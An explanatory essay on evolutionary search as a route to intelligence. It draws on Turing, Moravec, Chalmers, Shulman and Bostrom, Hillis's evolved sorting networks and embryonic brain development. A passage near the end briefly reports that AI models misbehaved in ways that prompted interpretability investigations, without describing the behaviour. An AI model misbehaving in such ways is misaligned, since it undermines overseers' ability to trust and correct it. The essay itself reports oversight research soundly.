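# Biological evolution as a search method for intelligence: the comparison with embryonic development and its limits for artificial systems

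## How evolution, development and learning divide the work

Evolutionary search solves problems by varying a population of candidate solutions, scoring each one, keeping or copying those that score better, and repeating. Engineers run it on computers to design circuits, antennas and neural networks, and Alan Turing proposed a form of it in 1948. Biological evolution works in much the same way, and it produced the human brain without any understanding of what a brain is. Similarly, an embryo's cells form a brain within months, though the genome in each cell contains no drawing of the finished organ. Biologists distinguish several processes that some writers conflate when they conclude from these facts that engineers could evolve an artificial intelligence without understanding intelligence.

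### Natural selection as a search

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently. Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. First, individuals of a species differ. Second, the differences are partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Third, different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In Darwin's own example, a wolf with longer legs catches more prey, starves less often and raises more pups, which inherit its long legs.

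An invented example shows how fast selection can spread a trait. Suppose one wolf in ten has long legs, long-legged wolves leave three surviving pups for every two left by the others, and pups take after their parents exactly. The long-legged share rises from 10 per cent to 14 in one generation and to 20 in the next, and it passes half in the sixth. The difference in surviving pups is enough to cause this change, without anything in the forest comparing the two kinds of wolf.

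Computer scientists call the rule that scores a candidate the fitness function. In nature the score is the number of surviving offspring, and nobody wrote the rule. For a wolf, the rule changes with the climate, the prey and the other wolves.

Evolution can be described as a search through a vast space of possible genomes, in which neighbouring points are one mutation apart. A population occupies a small patch of that space. Mutation and the mixing of parental genes place new individuals at nearby points, and unequal reproduction shifts the bulk of the population towards the points where offspring are more numerous. Where the population samples next therefore depends on how its earlier samples did, which is all that "search" has to mean here. The search needs no target, and the population need not keep moving. If each of two variants does better when it is the rarer one, the population settles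 at a mixture and stays there, even though all three of Lewontin's principles hold.

Darwin argued that an eye could begin as a light-sensitive patch and improve through many rounds of selection. Because selection has no target, each improvement had to increase the number of offspring at the time, whatever the organ might later become. An engineer, by contrast, chooses the fitness function with a result in mind. In their textbook *Neuroevolution*, named for the practice of evolving artificial neural networks, Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025) contrast the field's usual methods with natural evolution. Engineers have mostly used small populations and strong selection, so that the population converges quickly on the most promising candidates. Natural populations are very large, selection in them is weak, and many mutations have no effect on fitness. Variants with no present use can persist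 in them for a long time, and some become useful when conditions change. A computer program that follows the three principles exactly may therefore still be a poor copy of the natural process.

### From genotype to phenotype

Biologists distinguish the genotype, the inherited description of an organism, from the phenotype, the body that results from it. A wolf's genes are its genotype, and the legs it uses to catch prey are part of its phenotype. Development, such as the growth of an embryo, produces the phenotype from the genotype. The same terms apply to artificial networks, where the genotype is the string of numbers or rules that the evolutionary program mutates and the phenotype is the working network.

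In a computer, development can be trivial. A direct encoding lists every part of the result, such as one number for each connection in a network, so the program only has to read the list. An indirect encoding contains rules for building the result. Risi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a controller for a four-legged robot. With a direct encoding, evolution has to discover leg movement four times, once for each leg. With an indirect encoding, the genotype can describe a leg once and include an instruction to repeat it, shifting the timing slightly for each copy.

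Rules of this kind can be very simple. For example, a cell might make protein C if A is present and B is absent, and make B if A and C are both present. If it starts with only A, it makes C, then B, and then stops. The cell's final contents come from running the two rules and are not written in either one.

Animals with large brains must rely on rules for wiring them, because a mammal's genome is far too small to list every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons are wired almost identically from one individual to the next, comes closer to a direct encoding, in which each connection is specified separately. The type of encoding also affects the search, since a mutation in a direct encoding changes only one connection, but a mutation in a building rule may change all four legs together. Two programs with identical mutation and selection could therefore explore quite different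 sets of networks if they build the phenotype differently.

### Learning within a life

Experience continues to change the brain after development has produced it. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes animals as the product of two nested optimisation processes. The outer loop is evolution, which runs over generations, and the inner loop is learning, which runs within one life. Development sits between them. In each generation, every animal develops a brain and then learns with it before it reproduces or dies.

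The balance between innate and learned behaviour varies. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so the burrow plan is innate. A fruit-eating animal, by contrast, might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. Zador explains the balance by competition. If two species end up equally capable, one that performs at 98 per cent of its mature level from birth will displace one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Selection favours learning when the surroundings change too fast for inherited behaviour to keep up, or when learning leads to better performance in the end.

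What an animal learns does not enter its genes, so learning can affect evolution only by changing how many offspring the animal has. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed in a simulation that organisms able to learn evolved much faster than equivalent organisms that could not, even though nothing learned passed to the next generation. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. An animal whose genotype is close to a good solution can learn the rest during its life and so have more offspring. Fitness then rises gradually as genotypes approach the solution, rather than abruptly at the solution itself, so selection can favour genotypes that are only partly right.

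Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution and learning together. They briefly trained each network in a population, scored it, and bred the next generation from the weights that the best networks had before training. On a task of matching items to their attributes, an unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required standard, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, however, the evolved networks performed no better than the first generation had, so selection had improved only how fast they learned the task. The tenfold speedup also required training a whole population in each of the 4,000 generations, and it saved a single descendant only about 1,450 passes. The tasks were small, and the result shows that evolution can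 speed up later learning, but not that it reduces the total computation.

Few experiments include evolution, development and learning together. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (2013) observes that most networks evolved with artificial development cannot change during their "lifetime".

### Fitting a network of three parameters

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a further number called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Risi and colleagues explain that without this function, a network could represent nothing more complicated than a weighted sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training a network means finding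 parameter values that produce the right outputs.

The smallest useful example has one unit, two inputs and no activation function:

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂ + *b*

Suppose there are four training examples, with inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and correct answers 1, 3, 0 and 2. The values *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = 1 fit them perfectly, but both methods start with all three parameters at zero. The error is the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the correct answers, so it starts at 3.50.

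In this example, each round of mutation and selection makes four randomly changed copies of a parent, scores them, and keeps whichever scores best among the copies and their parent. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the error changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, here by 0.2 times its slope.

| Network | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *b* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
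| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Round 1, copy A (kept) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 2.13 |
| Round 1, copy B | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.57 |
| Round 1, copy C | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 4.19 |
| Round 1, copy D | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 3.25 |
| Round 2, copy E | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.39 |
| Round 2, copy F (kept) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.54 |
| Round 2, copy G | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 2.75 |
| Round 2, copy H | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.48 |
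| Gradient descent, step 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Gradient descent, step 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The random changes are one arbitrary draw, and another would do better or worse. The information that guides each move matters more than the result of this draw. Selection uses one score per copy, and only to identify the best of five networks, which takes a little over two bits of information per round. The score also doesn't show which of a copy's three changes helped. Copy F won the second round because its *b* improved greatly, even though its *w*₁ had moved from 0.5 to 0.3, away from the correct value of 2. Had *w*₁ stayed at 0.5, the error would have been 1.22.

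Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every parameter. The slope for *w*₁ is twice the average, over the four examples, of the error times *x*₁. At the start, the outputs are too low by 3 and by 2 on the two examples where *x*₁ is 1, so the slope is 2 × (−5 ÷ 4) = −2.5. The same calculation gives −1 for *w*₂ and −3 for *b*. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes by working backwards from the error, layer by layer.

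A slope only shows how the error changes near the current parameter values, though, so a step can move a parameter away from its correct value. The first step raised *w*₂ to 0.2, although its correct value is −1, because every output was too low or correct and raising any parameter reduced the error. By the second step, the slope for *w*₂ had changed sign and *w*₂ began to fall.

Some methods lie between these two. Evolution strategies, in the form that matters most for large networks, perturb the parameters at random, score the copies, and use both good and bad scores to estimate which direction is downhill. Risi and colleagues give the general formula. In the example, weighting the changes in copies A to D by how far each copy's error was below or above the average gives a direction of roughly +0.5 for *w*₁, −0.8 for *w*₂ and +0.6 for *b*. The true downhill direction is +2.5, +1 and +3,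 so the estimate from four copies has the right sign for two of the three parameters. More copies would improve the estimate, but each requires another evaluation. The number of evaluations a network with millions of parameters would need depends heavily on the problem.

Selection has the advantage of needing only the final score. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters and a calculation it can trace backwards, but many tasks provide only a win or a loss at the end. When gradients are available, they are usually worth using. Risi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on new examples with gradient descent. The best of their four evolutionary methods, with a population of 101, reached 98.1 per cent, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4 per cent. These figures come from single runs and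 do not account for the computation used.

The training of an artificial network also has no exact counterpart in biology. Zador points out that a network that starts from random values has to acquire in training both what an animal learns and what evolution has already built into the animal. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for this as "supervised learning". Training therefore covers more than the learning an animal does in childhood, but it also uses information differently from evolution.

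### Two separate questions

Neither method in the example required anyone to know why 2, −1 and 1 were the right values. A person supplied the examples, the measure of error and the form of the network, and the procedure found the values. This raises the question of whether such a procedure can produce intelligence when nobody understands how the result works, and how much a person must still understand to set it up. A second question is whether evolutionary search is an efficient way to produce intelligence, given how little information each score provides. Evidence on one question does not settle the other, because a search may be certain to succeed eventually and still need more computation than anyone will ever have. Even if intelligence can be produced without understanding how it works, gradient descent may need less computation than evolutionary search.

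## The argument that evolution can make intelligence without understanding it

Alan Turing came to the idea by estimating the work needed to program a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. He doubted that the program would need more than about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. Turing (1950) wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program.

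Turing did not expect the first child program to be a good one, so his experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. Teaching happens inside this outer loop, much as an animal's learning happens inside evolution.

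Turing had two reasons to think that the experimenter would be quicker than natural selection. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent judge might see them sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because anyone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Both reasons depend on the experimenter having some understanding of the machine. But Turing also says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought this would be most true late in the education of a machine whose child program was already well tried. The hope of speed therefore rests on what the experimenter knows about the child program, which may be much more than the experimenter knows about the adult machine.

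Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. Evolutionary search has the same limit when each trial returns only a single score.

### Flight, and how hard the problem is

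The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that if something has evolved naturally, we can be confident that designing an equally good version is not impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought intelligent animals had likewise shown that machine intelligence was possible.

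Moravec also put the claim the other way round, saying that if a device is so hard to design that our technology cannot build it, we should not expect to find it in nature. This is too strong, because no laboratory in 1976 could build a living cell, though cells were common in nature. The weaker claim that nothing in nature is impossible to build seems safe enough, but it sets no limit on how long the building might take.

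Flight is an awkward example for the argument that understanding is unnecessary, because engineers designed the aeroplane rather than evolving it. Moravec thought that people refine the theory of lift and turbulence best after some experience with poor aeroplanes, so building can come before theory without replacing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* gives a sceptic's reply that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and that engineers might have had to do the same, adjusting their blueprints after each generation of crashes. On the essay's data, the optimist who forecast flight from the power and weight of engines was still right. Engineers built aeroplanes without repeating evolution's search, though a wing may be much easier to work out than a brain.

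*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, raises different doubts about a closely related essay. It accepts that the shortest path to human-level intelligence may include a millionfold increase in processing power, but finds no guarantee that the ideas of the time would reach that level even with a billionfold increase. The note also rejects the inference that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them, since evolution could not have arrived at some possible designs. An engineer might therefore find a better route than nature's, so evolution's success is only weak evidence about which method will work soonest.

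Intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable animals, and Moravec (2000) later proposed in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* to develop robots deliberately along the same course. He wrote that this path "demands no great theories or insights", though he granted that they help. Engineers had designed every robot he listed, from a light-seeking "tortoise" of about 1950 to machines that mapped rooms in three dimensions. He expected commercial competition to drive later improvements, and computers to increasingly take over the search for designs. The robots would evolve only in a loose sense, since people who knew what they were trying to improve would supply most of the variations.

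### Chalmers's two premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a short version of the argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution produced it, then we can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long (within centuries). Therefore we will, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban stops us. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

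Chalmers noted that someone might resist the argument by holding that evolution had outside help, needed an enormous amount of luck, or followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. A critic who believes in a miracle or in extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes more plausible. The change clarifies the dispute but does not settle how much luck there was. A merely complex history also remains a reason to doubt the second premise, since a mechanical process can still be too long to repeat.

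Chalmers had given a talk on the subject the year before, and the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) criticized it harshly. According to the blog, he predicted that superhuman AI would come from simulated evolution in a virtual environment, and so confused natural selection with artificial selection and physical evolution with virtual evolution. The complaint has some merit, because facts about animals that lived or died in a physical world do not automatically apply to programs that a person scores. But the published paper presents artificial evolution as only one possible path, alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. Chalmers doubted direct programming but did not rule out the others. His second premise is therefore about what people can achieve by some method, and it leaves open whether they will understand what they are making.

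### Two arguments with a common start

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish two arguments that appeal to evolution. One is about how difficult it is to make intelligence, and the other is about what evolutionary algorithms would achieve on fast enough computers. Both arguments share their first two premises.

| Step | From the difficulty of the problem | From evolutionary algorithms |
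|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
| 2 | If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same. |
| 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection performed. |
| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | (No further premise.) |
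| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | Evolutionary algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, human-level intelligence included. |

Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise, that evolution produced human intelligence, as well established. The second premise is that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard", which means roughly that evolution can produce it through a smooth path of small improvements, without extraordinary luck. This premise is shakier than it looks, since every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, however rare such an outcome is.

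The argument from difficulty may be circular because of its third premise, that a problem blind evolution could solve should be manageable for engineers. One reason to accept this premise is that engineers are good at solving problems and getting better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for such optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, since anyone who takes it for granted has assumed most of the conclusion. Too much optimism makes the argument unnecessary, because if engineers could solve even the problems that defeat evolution, it would not matter what evolution had achieved. The argument is therefore useful only to someone who thinks that engineers can roughly keep up with evolution but is unsure whether they can beat it.

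A defender might answer that engineers could, at worst, run evolution again on a computer. This replaces the argument from difficulty with the argument from algorithms, which requires enough computing power but no general faith in engineers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward simulation would remain far out of reach even after another century of faster computers, so feasibility would depend on how much computation a cleverer search could save. Without an estimate of that saving, they say, one has to fall back on the argument from difficulty. Each argument is therefore liable to depend on the other where it is itself weakest.

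The argument from difficulty is compatible with engineers first working out a complete theory of intelligence and then building a machine from it. Only the argument from algorithms describes a way to produce machine intelligence without such a theory.

### Hillis's sorting networks

The computer designer Danny Hillis tried the second idea on a small scale. He had invented the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors, which suited evolutionary search because it could score a whole population at once. In an essay from the same period, *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988), he considered the hope that intelligence might emerge from a large enough collection of simple parts, so that people could build it before they understood it. He found the idea seductive but useless on its own as a guide to building anything. Still, he believed that "a little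 understanding could go a long way", and gave his own evolved programs for sorting numbers as one example.

The programs were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, it is enough to compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Given 3, 1, 2, the first comparison produces 1, 3, 2, the second produces 1, 2, 3, and the third changes nothing. It is easy to explain why this always works. The first two comparisons move the largest number to the end, and the third puts the other two in order.

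The best arrangement for sixteen numbers is far from obvious. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that needed 65 comparisons, or exchanges, and conjectured that no network could use fewer. Others reduced this to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found a network with 60. That was still the record when Hillis (1990) applied simulated evolution to the problem in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*.

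He evolved a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network by the share of a sample of test lists that it sorted correctly, and only the better half of each generation bred. Each genotype was a string of numbers giving the positions to compare. Mating spliced two parents' strings together, and about one site in a thousand mutated. He placed the networks on a grid, where they mated with near neighbours.

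A fairly good solution usually appeared early and spread. Where several equally good solutions arose, each took over a region, and crosses between regions produced offspring that did not work. Progress then mostly stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges, the same number as a network built by the general method of 1962.

Hillis found two faults in the runs. The population got stuck at solutions that it could improve only by first getting worse. Most of the tests had also become too easy. Nearly every surviving network passed them, so the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones. To fix both faults, he added a second evolving population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. As soon as many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed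 it multiplied, and the networks lost their advantage. Runs with parasites did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and each generation took less computing because a few hard tests were enough.

| Network for 16 numbers | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Best human design, 1962 | 65 |
| Best human design, 1964 | 63 |
| Best human design, 1969 (Green) | 60 |
| Evolved without parasites | 65 |
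| Evolved with parasites | 61 |

Evolution with parasites therefore beat most of the experts and came within one exchange of the best. Valsalam, who later combined evolution with symmetry to build such networks, still listed Green's as the hand-made design for sixteen inputs and noted that nobody knew whether 60 exchanges was the minimum.

Hillis returned to these programs in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, part of a filmed interview from October 2016. The programs sorted numbers much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of them but could not explain why the instructions sorted numbers perfectly, whereas one can explain why the network of three comparisons works. He concluded that people could evolve an artificial intelligence "without really quite understanding how it works". He added the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists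 know its complete wiring but, in his opinion, still cannot explain how it works.

The example supports his point that a person can make a working program without being able to explain it. It is much weaker evidence that evolution can succeed without anyone understanding the task, because people already understood sorting completely and Hillis put a good deal of this knowledge into the search. Most of the shortest known networks begin with the same 32 exchanges, and he started the whole population with them. If the best network kept them all, evolution found only 29 of its 61 exchanges. He also chose an encoding that produced networks of 60 to 120 exchanges, with the lower limit set to match Green's record, so the search could at best have tied with the human design unless some exchange did nothing.

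### What the maker still has to know

"Without understanding" can refer to different kinds of ignorance. Hillis could not explain the finished networks, but he knew what they were for and learned a fair amount about the search that made them. In 1988 he admitted that if the simulation had not produced working programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. Two years later he had fixed a simulation that was getting stuck. He did this by studying the population and the tests, without needing to know how any one network sorted its numbers.

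Someone must also choose the fitness function, the encoding and the environment. The fitness function was simple to choose for sorting, because anyone can see whether a list is in order, but nobody has an equally exact test for general intelligence. For a network that sorts sixteen numbers, 65,536 tests are enough to prove it correct, because of a theorem that a network which sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list.

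A natural reply is that this takes much less knowledge than designing a mind, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Experts took seven years to reduce a sorting network from 65 exchanges to 60, while a computer can check a finished network by brute force. Natural selection used an even cruder score, the number of surviving offspring, which does not directly measure intelligence. Hillis's essay draws a comparison with physics, where physicists can simulate whirlpools using imaginary particles that all have the same mass, move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. The particles are quite unlike real molecules, but their flow looks like that of a real fluid because the rules conserve energy and the number of particles. The modellers did not have to solve the equations for the flow, but they did have to know which features of a fluid mattered,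 and Hillis stressed that they knew a lot about fluids.

I think the reply is right about the finished product and too quick about the preparation. -- 

Hillis's plan for evolving an intelligence shows how much preparation would be needed. In Web of Stories' *How to create an intelligence*, he describes a box with one switch and one light, which a machine must learn to control. He would then add switches, lights and hidden internal states, move on to something like a video game, and eventually use systems as complicated as a simulated human body receiving medicines. The boxes might evolve too, becoming harder to control as the machines improved, like the parasites in the sorting experiment.

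In Web of Stories' *Programming an intelligence for solving complex problems*, Hillis says the hardest part would be finding a domain that allows steady progress from very simple problems to complicated ones. He would seed the population with parts that already work, such as known neural network algorithms, and let evolution determine how far to use or change them. This plan includes several guesses about what intelligence needs, though it doesn't amount to a theory of intelligence. A bad guess could leave the population stuck or take it somewhere useless. Hillis was also unsure that he had enough computing power. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, he says he had been "off by a million" before and might be again.

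The environment raises the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom consider a sceptic who insists that intelligence can evolve only in a world much like our ancestors', which would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. They think it more plausible that an artificial environment designed to favour abstract reasoning over fast instinct would do better. But to build such an environment, the designers must have some idea of which abilities matter and what sort of problem would make them evolve.

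Knowledge and computation can therefore partly replace each other. Turing's experimenter saves time by tracing the causes of weaknesses, and Hillis saved time by noticing that his tests had become too easy. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to save computation by skipping the evolution of immune systems and not repeating mutations that have always been lethal. A maker who knew none of these things might still succeed, but would need an amount of trial and error closer to nature's, so the argument would depend more on cheap computing.

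Hillis himself thinks that some evolved things can be explained. Elsewhere in the Web of Stories interview, he says people can explain the body quite well as a set of parts with separate jobs, such as the heart, which pumps the blood, and the kidneys, which clean it. He believes that the features that let nature evolve a body quickly also make it understandable. If he is right, an evolved intelligence might be easier to explain than his sorting networks were.

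### What trained neural networks have settled

Engineers have since made capable systems that they cannot fully explain, mainly by using gradient descent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this with evolution in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that gradient descent does not require its users to understand intelligence either. They accept that understanding may help in practice, but deny that it has to come first.

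Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how the finished networks work, have found this hard. On its *Transformer Circuits Thread* page, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team's main aim was to understand a network's mechanisms fully by dividing it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. It did so partly because of this difficulty and partly because models had misbehaved in ways that needed immediate investigation. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*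 (2025).

Researchers can partly understand the networks. Lindsey describes methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted. But this research begins with a model that already works, so the understanding comes after the model is built.

Trained networks therefore settle the narrower question in favour of Turing and Hillis. People can make a system that does intellectual work without first having a theory of how it will do so, though they still need plenty of other knowledge. Hillis remarked of a Go-playing program that some human had adjusted the number of layers and examples, and he wanted evolution to take over that job. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human-written text. Hillis guessed something similar in 1988, when he wrote that an emergent system would not be intelligent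 by itself and that people would have to "inoculate" it with human knowledge, rather as they teach a child.

The success of these networks is much weaker evidence for evolutionary search. Gradient descent can produce a capable network without a theory of intelligence, but it has far more information to go on than selection does. To do the same, selection might need more computing than people are likely to have.

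## How cells form a brain, and what the comparison shows

Embryonic development, like evolution, appears to produce intelligence without understanding. A human embryo forms most of a brain in nine months, while evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people. Whether development counts as a second case, separate from evolution, depends on what the cells do and where their instructions came from.

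### From one cell to a wired brain

Nearly every cell in an embryo carries the same genome, so cells become different by using different genes. Often the first difference comes from a chemical gradient. A group of cells releases a signalling molecule, called a morphogen, whose concentration falls with distance. If cells switch on gene A above a concentration of 8 units and gene B above 3, for example, cells near the source use both genes, cells further away use only B, and distant cells use neither. Three kinds of tissue then appear in a fixed order, although each cell has responded only to the concentration around it. In the future spinal cord, a strip of cells along the underside releases a morphogen called Sonic hedgehog, and different types of neuron form at different distances from the strip.

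Genes also switch one another on and off. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives the standard example from bacteria, which make the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most genes respond in a graded and noisy way. Each new cell starts with a particular stock of proteins and with some of its DNA packed out of reach, so the same signal can have different effects in two cells with different histories. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, interviewed in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), compares the genome to a book that no cell can just open at page 255. To reach a given passage, a cell may need some 30 proteins that would hardly ever occur together by chance.

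*Physical biology of human brain development* (Budday, Steinmann and Kuhl, 2015) dates the later steps. By about day 30 the embryo has a closed tube that will become the brain and spinal cord. At first each cell lining the tube divides into two of the same kind, so the number of cells doubles with each round. Thirty-seven doublings would turn one cell into more than 100 billion. From about the fifth week the cells begin to divide unequally. One daughter cell stays and keeps dividing, and the other becomes a neuron or an intermediate cell that will produce neurons. The embryo adds as many as 250,000 neurons a minute.

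The new neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, climb outwards along fibres that the dividing cells have stretched across the tissue. The earliest neurons form the deepest layer. Later ones travel past them and settle further out, where cells near the surface stop them, so a neuron's layer depends largely on when it formed. By week 18 the cortex has six distinct layers. The surface stays smooth until about week 24 and then begins to fold. Budday and her colleagues model this as buckling that occurs because the outer layer expands faster than the tissue beneath it. Researchers still disagree about how much the pull of nerve fibres contributes, but in either case much of the folding results from ordinary mechanical forces.

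Each neuron also has to connect to the right partners, some of them far away. It sends out an axon, the long fibre that will carry its signals, and the axon's tip, called the growth cone, senses chemicals as it grows. *Neuronal guidance genes in health and diseases* (Yuasa-Kawada, Kinoshita-Kawada and colleagues, 2022) describes how some axons cross from one side of the spinal cord to the other. Cells at the midline release netrin, which attracts these axons, and Slit, which repels them. Axons approaching the midline carry little of the receptor for Slit, so they keep growing towards it. As they cross, they carry more of the receptor, and Slit then drives them onwards and keeps them from turning back. In fruit flies with a faulty receptor gene, axons cross repeatedly, so its discoverers named the gene *roundabout*. A second gene, *commissureless*, normally keeps the receptor scarce, and in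 flies without it the axons never cross.

The same guidance molecule can attract one part of a neuron and repel another, depending on the chemistry inside each part. An embryo can steer many axons with a few gene families by using these molecules in different combinations and at different times.

Growing axons can cover long distances in short stages. In a grasshopper's leg, the first sensory axons grow toward the central nervous system from one "guidepost" cell to the next, changing direction at each, instead of taking the shortest route. *UNC-6/Netrin promotes both adhesion and directed growth within a single axon* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the axons went astray after researchers destroyed the guidepost cells. If the axons had been following a plan of the leg, they presumably could have found their way without those cells.

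The young brain then makes more connections than it will keep. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses, the junctions between neurons, under an electron microscope. According to *Effect of Neuroinflammation on Synaptic Organization and Function in the Developing Brain*, he found that their number keeps rising after birth and later declines to a stable level. *Cortical Malformations* puts the peak at about 3 months in the part of the cortex that handles hearing, 8 to 12 months in the part that handles vision, and 2 to 4 years in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

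Activity helps determine which connections survive. Connections between neurons that repeatedly fire together tend to strengthen, and little-used ones tend to weaken and disappear. Some of this activity begins before the eyes have seen anything, when waves of firing sweep across the retina. Later activity depends on experience. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first months and found that its visual cortex then responded almost entirely to the other eye.

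### Why the genome must hold rules

No cell follows a plan of the finished brain at any stage, and the genome is too small to contain a complete one. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take at least 3.65 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this gap the genomic bottleneck and rounds it up to six orders of magnitude.

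The result also holds under assumptions that reduce the number of bits needed. For instance, the order in which a neuron's targets are listed doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about a quarter of the bits. Most connections are also local, so the table includes a case in which each neuron's 1,000 targets come from only 10,000 candidates.

| Case | Bits needed for the list | Bits in the genome | List divided by genome |
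|---|---|---|---|
| Human, any neuron can be a target | 3.65 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | 600,000 |
| The same, ignoring order | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | 470,000 |
| Human, 10,000 candidates per neuron, ignoring order | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁹ | 80,000 |
| Roundworm, 302 neurons and 7,000 connections | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.0003 |

The roundworm's genome has ample room for a complete list of its neural connections, which fits the fact that the wiring is nearly identical from one worm to the next. The human genome is too small for such a list and has to hold rules instead. A short rule can specify the wiring of any number of neurons. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, though he admits that such a brain would not be very interesting. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex, too, consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and the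 visual and auditory cortex are wired in much the same way.

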